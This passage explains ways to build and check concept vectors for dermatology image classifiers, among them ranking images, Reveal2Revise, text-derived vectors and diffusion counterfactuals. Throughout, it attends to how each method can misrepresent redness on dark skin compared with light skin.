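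To find out what a vector represents, the user can rank images by how far they lie along it and look at both ends of the list. Each patient group needs its own list, since a combined list might have only images of light skin at the top. Janizek and colleagues used this approach to discover ink marks associated with the label "purpura". They describe their method as a tool for generating hypotheses that people must then test.

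In convolutional networks, the user can also check which regions of the image contribute most to a vector. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network, the vectors for clinical concepts relied mainly on the centre of the image, where the lesion is. If a minority group's vector relied on the edges instead, it would probably be measuring something other than the lesion.

The strongest check is to change the concept in real images and record the model's output. If the TCAV score for dark skin is 0.9, adding redness should raise the output for "abnormal" in most dark-skin images. Earlier experiments did this with ink dots and pasted instruments, which look much the same on everyone. Redness is harder to add, because a filter that adds red would make dark skin look unlike any patient's. A dermatologist would have to approve the edits for each group, and the user should try several amounts of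 redness, since TCAV measures the effect of only a very small change.

### Finding more examples with a first vector

When labelled images are scarce, a rough concept vector can help find more examples. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) added this method to Reveal2Revise, a framework for finding and removing shortcuts. The software fits a vector on a few known examples and ranks the remaining images along it. An expert checks the top-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the software then fits the vector again.

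They tested the ranking on artefacts such as rulers, plasters and pacemakers. Vectors generally ranked the images better than single activations did, but the results depended on the layer. Pacemakers were easy to find from later layers but not from early ones. Some of the highest-ranked "clean" images contained rulers or pacemakers that annotators had missed.

Searching with the first vector risks finding mostly images from the patient groups it already represents. In the earlier two-activation example, redness moved light-skin images by 1 along the majority's vector and dark-skin images by only 0.2. Suppose images also vary along the vector with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the expert checks every image above 1. The search would find half of the red light-skin images but only about 5% of the red dark-skin ones. Adding these images to the concept set would make it even less balanced.

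Ranking each group's images separately and checking equal numbers from each would help, as would checking a random sample of lower-ranked images. But the highest-ranked dark-skin images will still be those whose redness most resembles redness on light skin. Pahde and colleagues warn that poorly chosen examples limit a concept vector's accuracy, and that a melanoma model may confuse a lesion's colours with natural variation in skin tone.

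### Vectors from text

Another option is to describe the concept in words. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues use CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space. They run a large set of photographs through both CLIP and the network under study, then train a linear layer to convert the network's activations into CLIP's. The user can then compare any image's converted activations with CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "red food".

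This method recognised 28 labelled attributes in everyday photographs with an AUC of 0.8. However, TCAV needs a direction in the network's own layer, so the conversion would have to run the other way, from CLIP to the network, which Moayeri and colleagues found less effective. They did not test medical images or compare patient groups.

Defining a concept with text removes the need for concept images and lets the user write a separate description for each skin tone. But the text model learns what the words mean from its training images and captions, so the concept still depends on examples, which the user can't inspect. *Derm1M* (2025) reports that CLIP struggles with dermatology and offers a dataset with 130 clinical concepts for training a specialised version. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that an existing specialised model, MONET, was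 trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks. If those sources mostly use "erythema" for red patches on light skin, the concept vector will reflect that. The photographs used to fit the conversion can add further bias.

Training a model on medical data doesn't guarantee that it performs equally well for every patient group. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examine this problem in models that detect many diseases without explicit labels. *LG-CAV* (2024) also uses a vision-language model to guide the training of concept vectors, so it shares the risk. Whichever method they choose, users still need some labelled images from every group to check the result. They need fewer than they would to fit a vector, because estimating one AUC is easier than estimating a direction in 1,000 dimensions.

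### Directions from generated images

Image generators make it possible to compare each patient's image with an altered version of it. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, used 29,468 skin lesion images with eight diagnoses. A generator altered each image until a classifier changed its diagnosis, producing a "counterfactual". An encoder turned each version into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the software subtracted one list from the other. It grouped similar differences into clusters and used the average of each cluster as a concept direction.

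The researchers named the directions afterwards, calling one "central purplish veil". Moving new images along six of them raised the probability of the intended diagnosis in 70% to 85% of cases. In a late layer of the classifier, the TCAV scores ranged from 0.64 to 1. High scores are less impressive here than usual because the classifier had guided the generator towards changes that raise the output.

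Paired pictures help across patient groups because both show the same person, so skin tone cancels out of the difference if the generator leaves it unchanged. However, the generator may alter skin tone. Many of the directions added pink or violet regardless of the target diagnosis, and Varshney and colleagues couldn't tell whether these colours came from the generator, the classifier or real signs of disease. Colour errors are especially serious in a study of redness.

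Small groups could also remain a problem. The method found no reliable direction for ordinary moles, probably because they were so common in the data that few images were left to convert. A rare patient group would likewise provide few pairs, and a generator trained on few dark-skin images might add redness to dark skin as it appears on light skin. Such errors could occur even in realistic images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but a convincing image can still show a sign in a form that doesn't occur in that group of patients.
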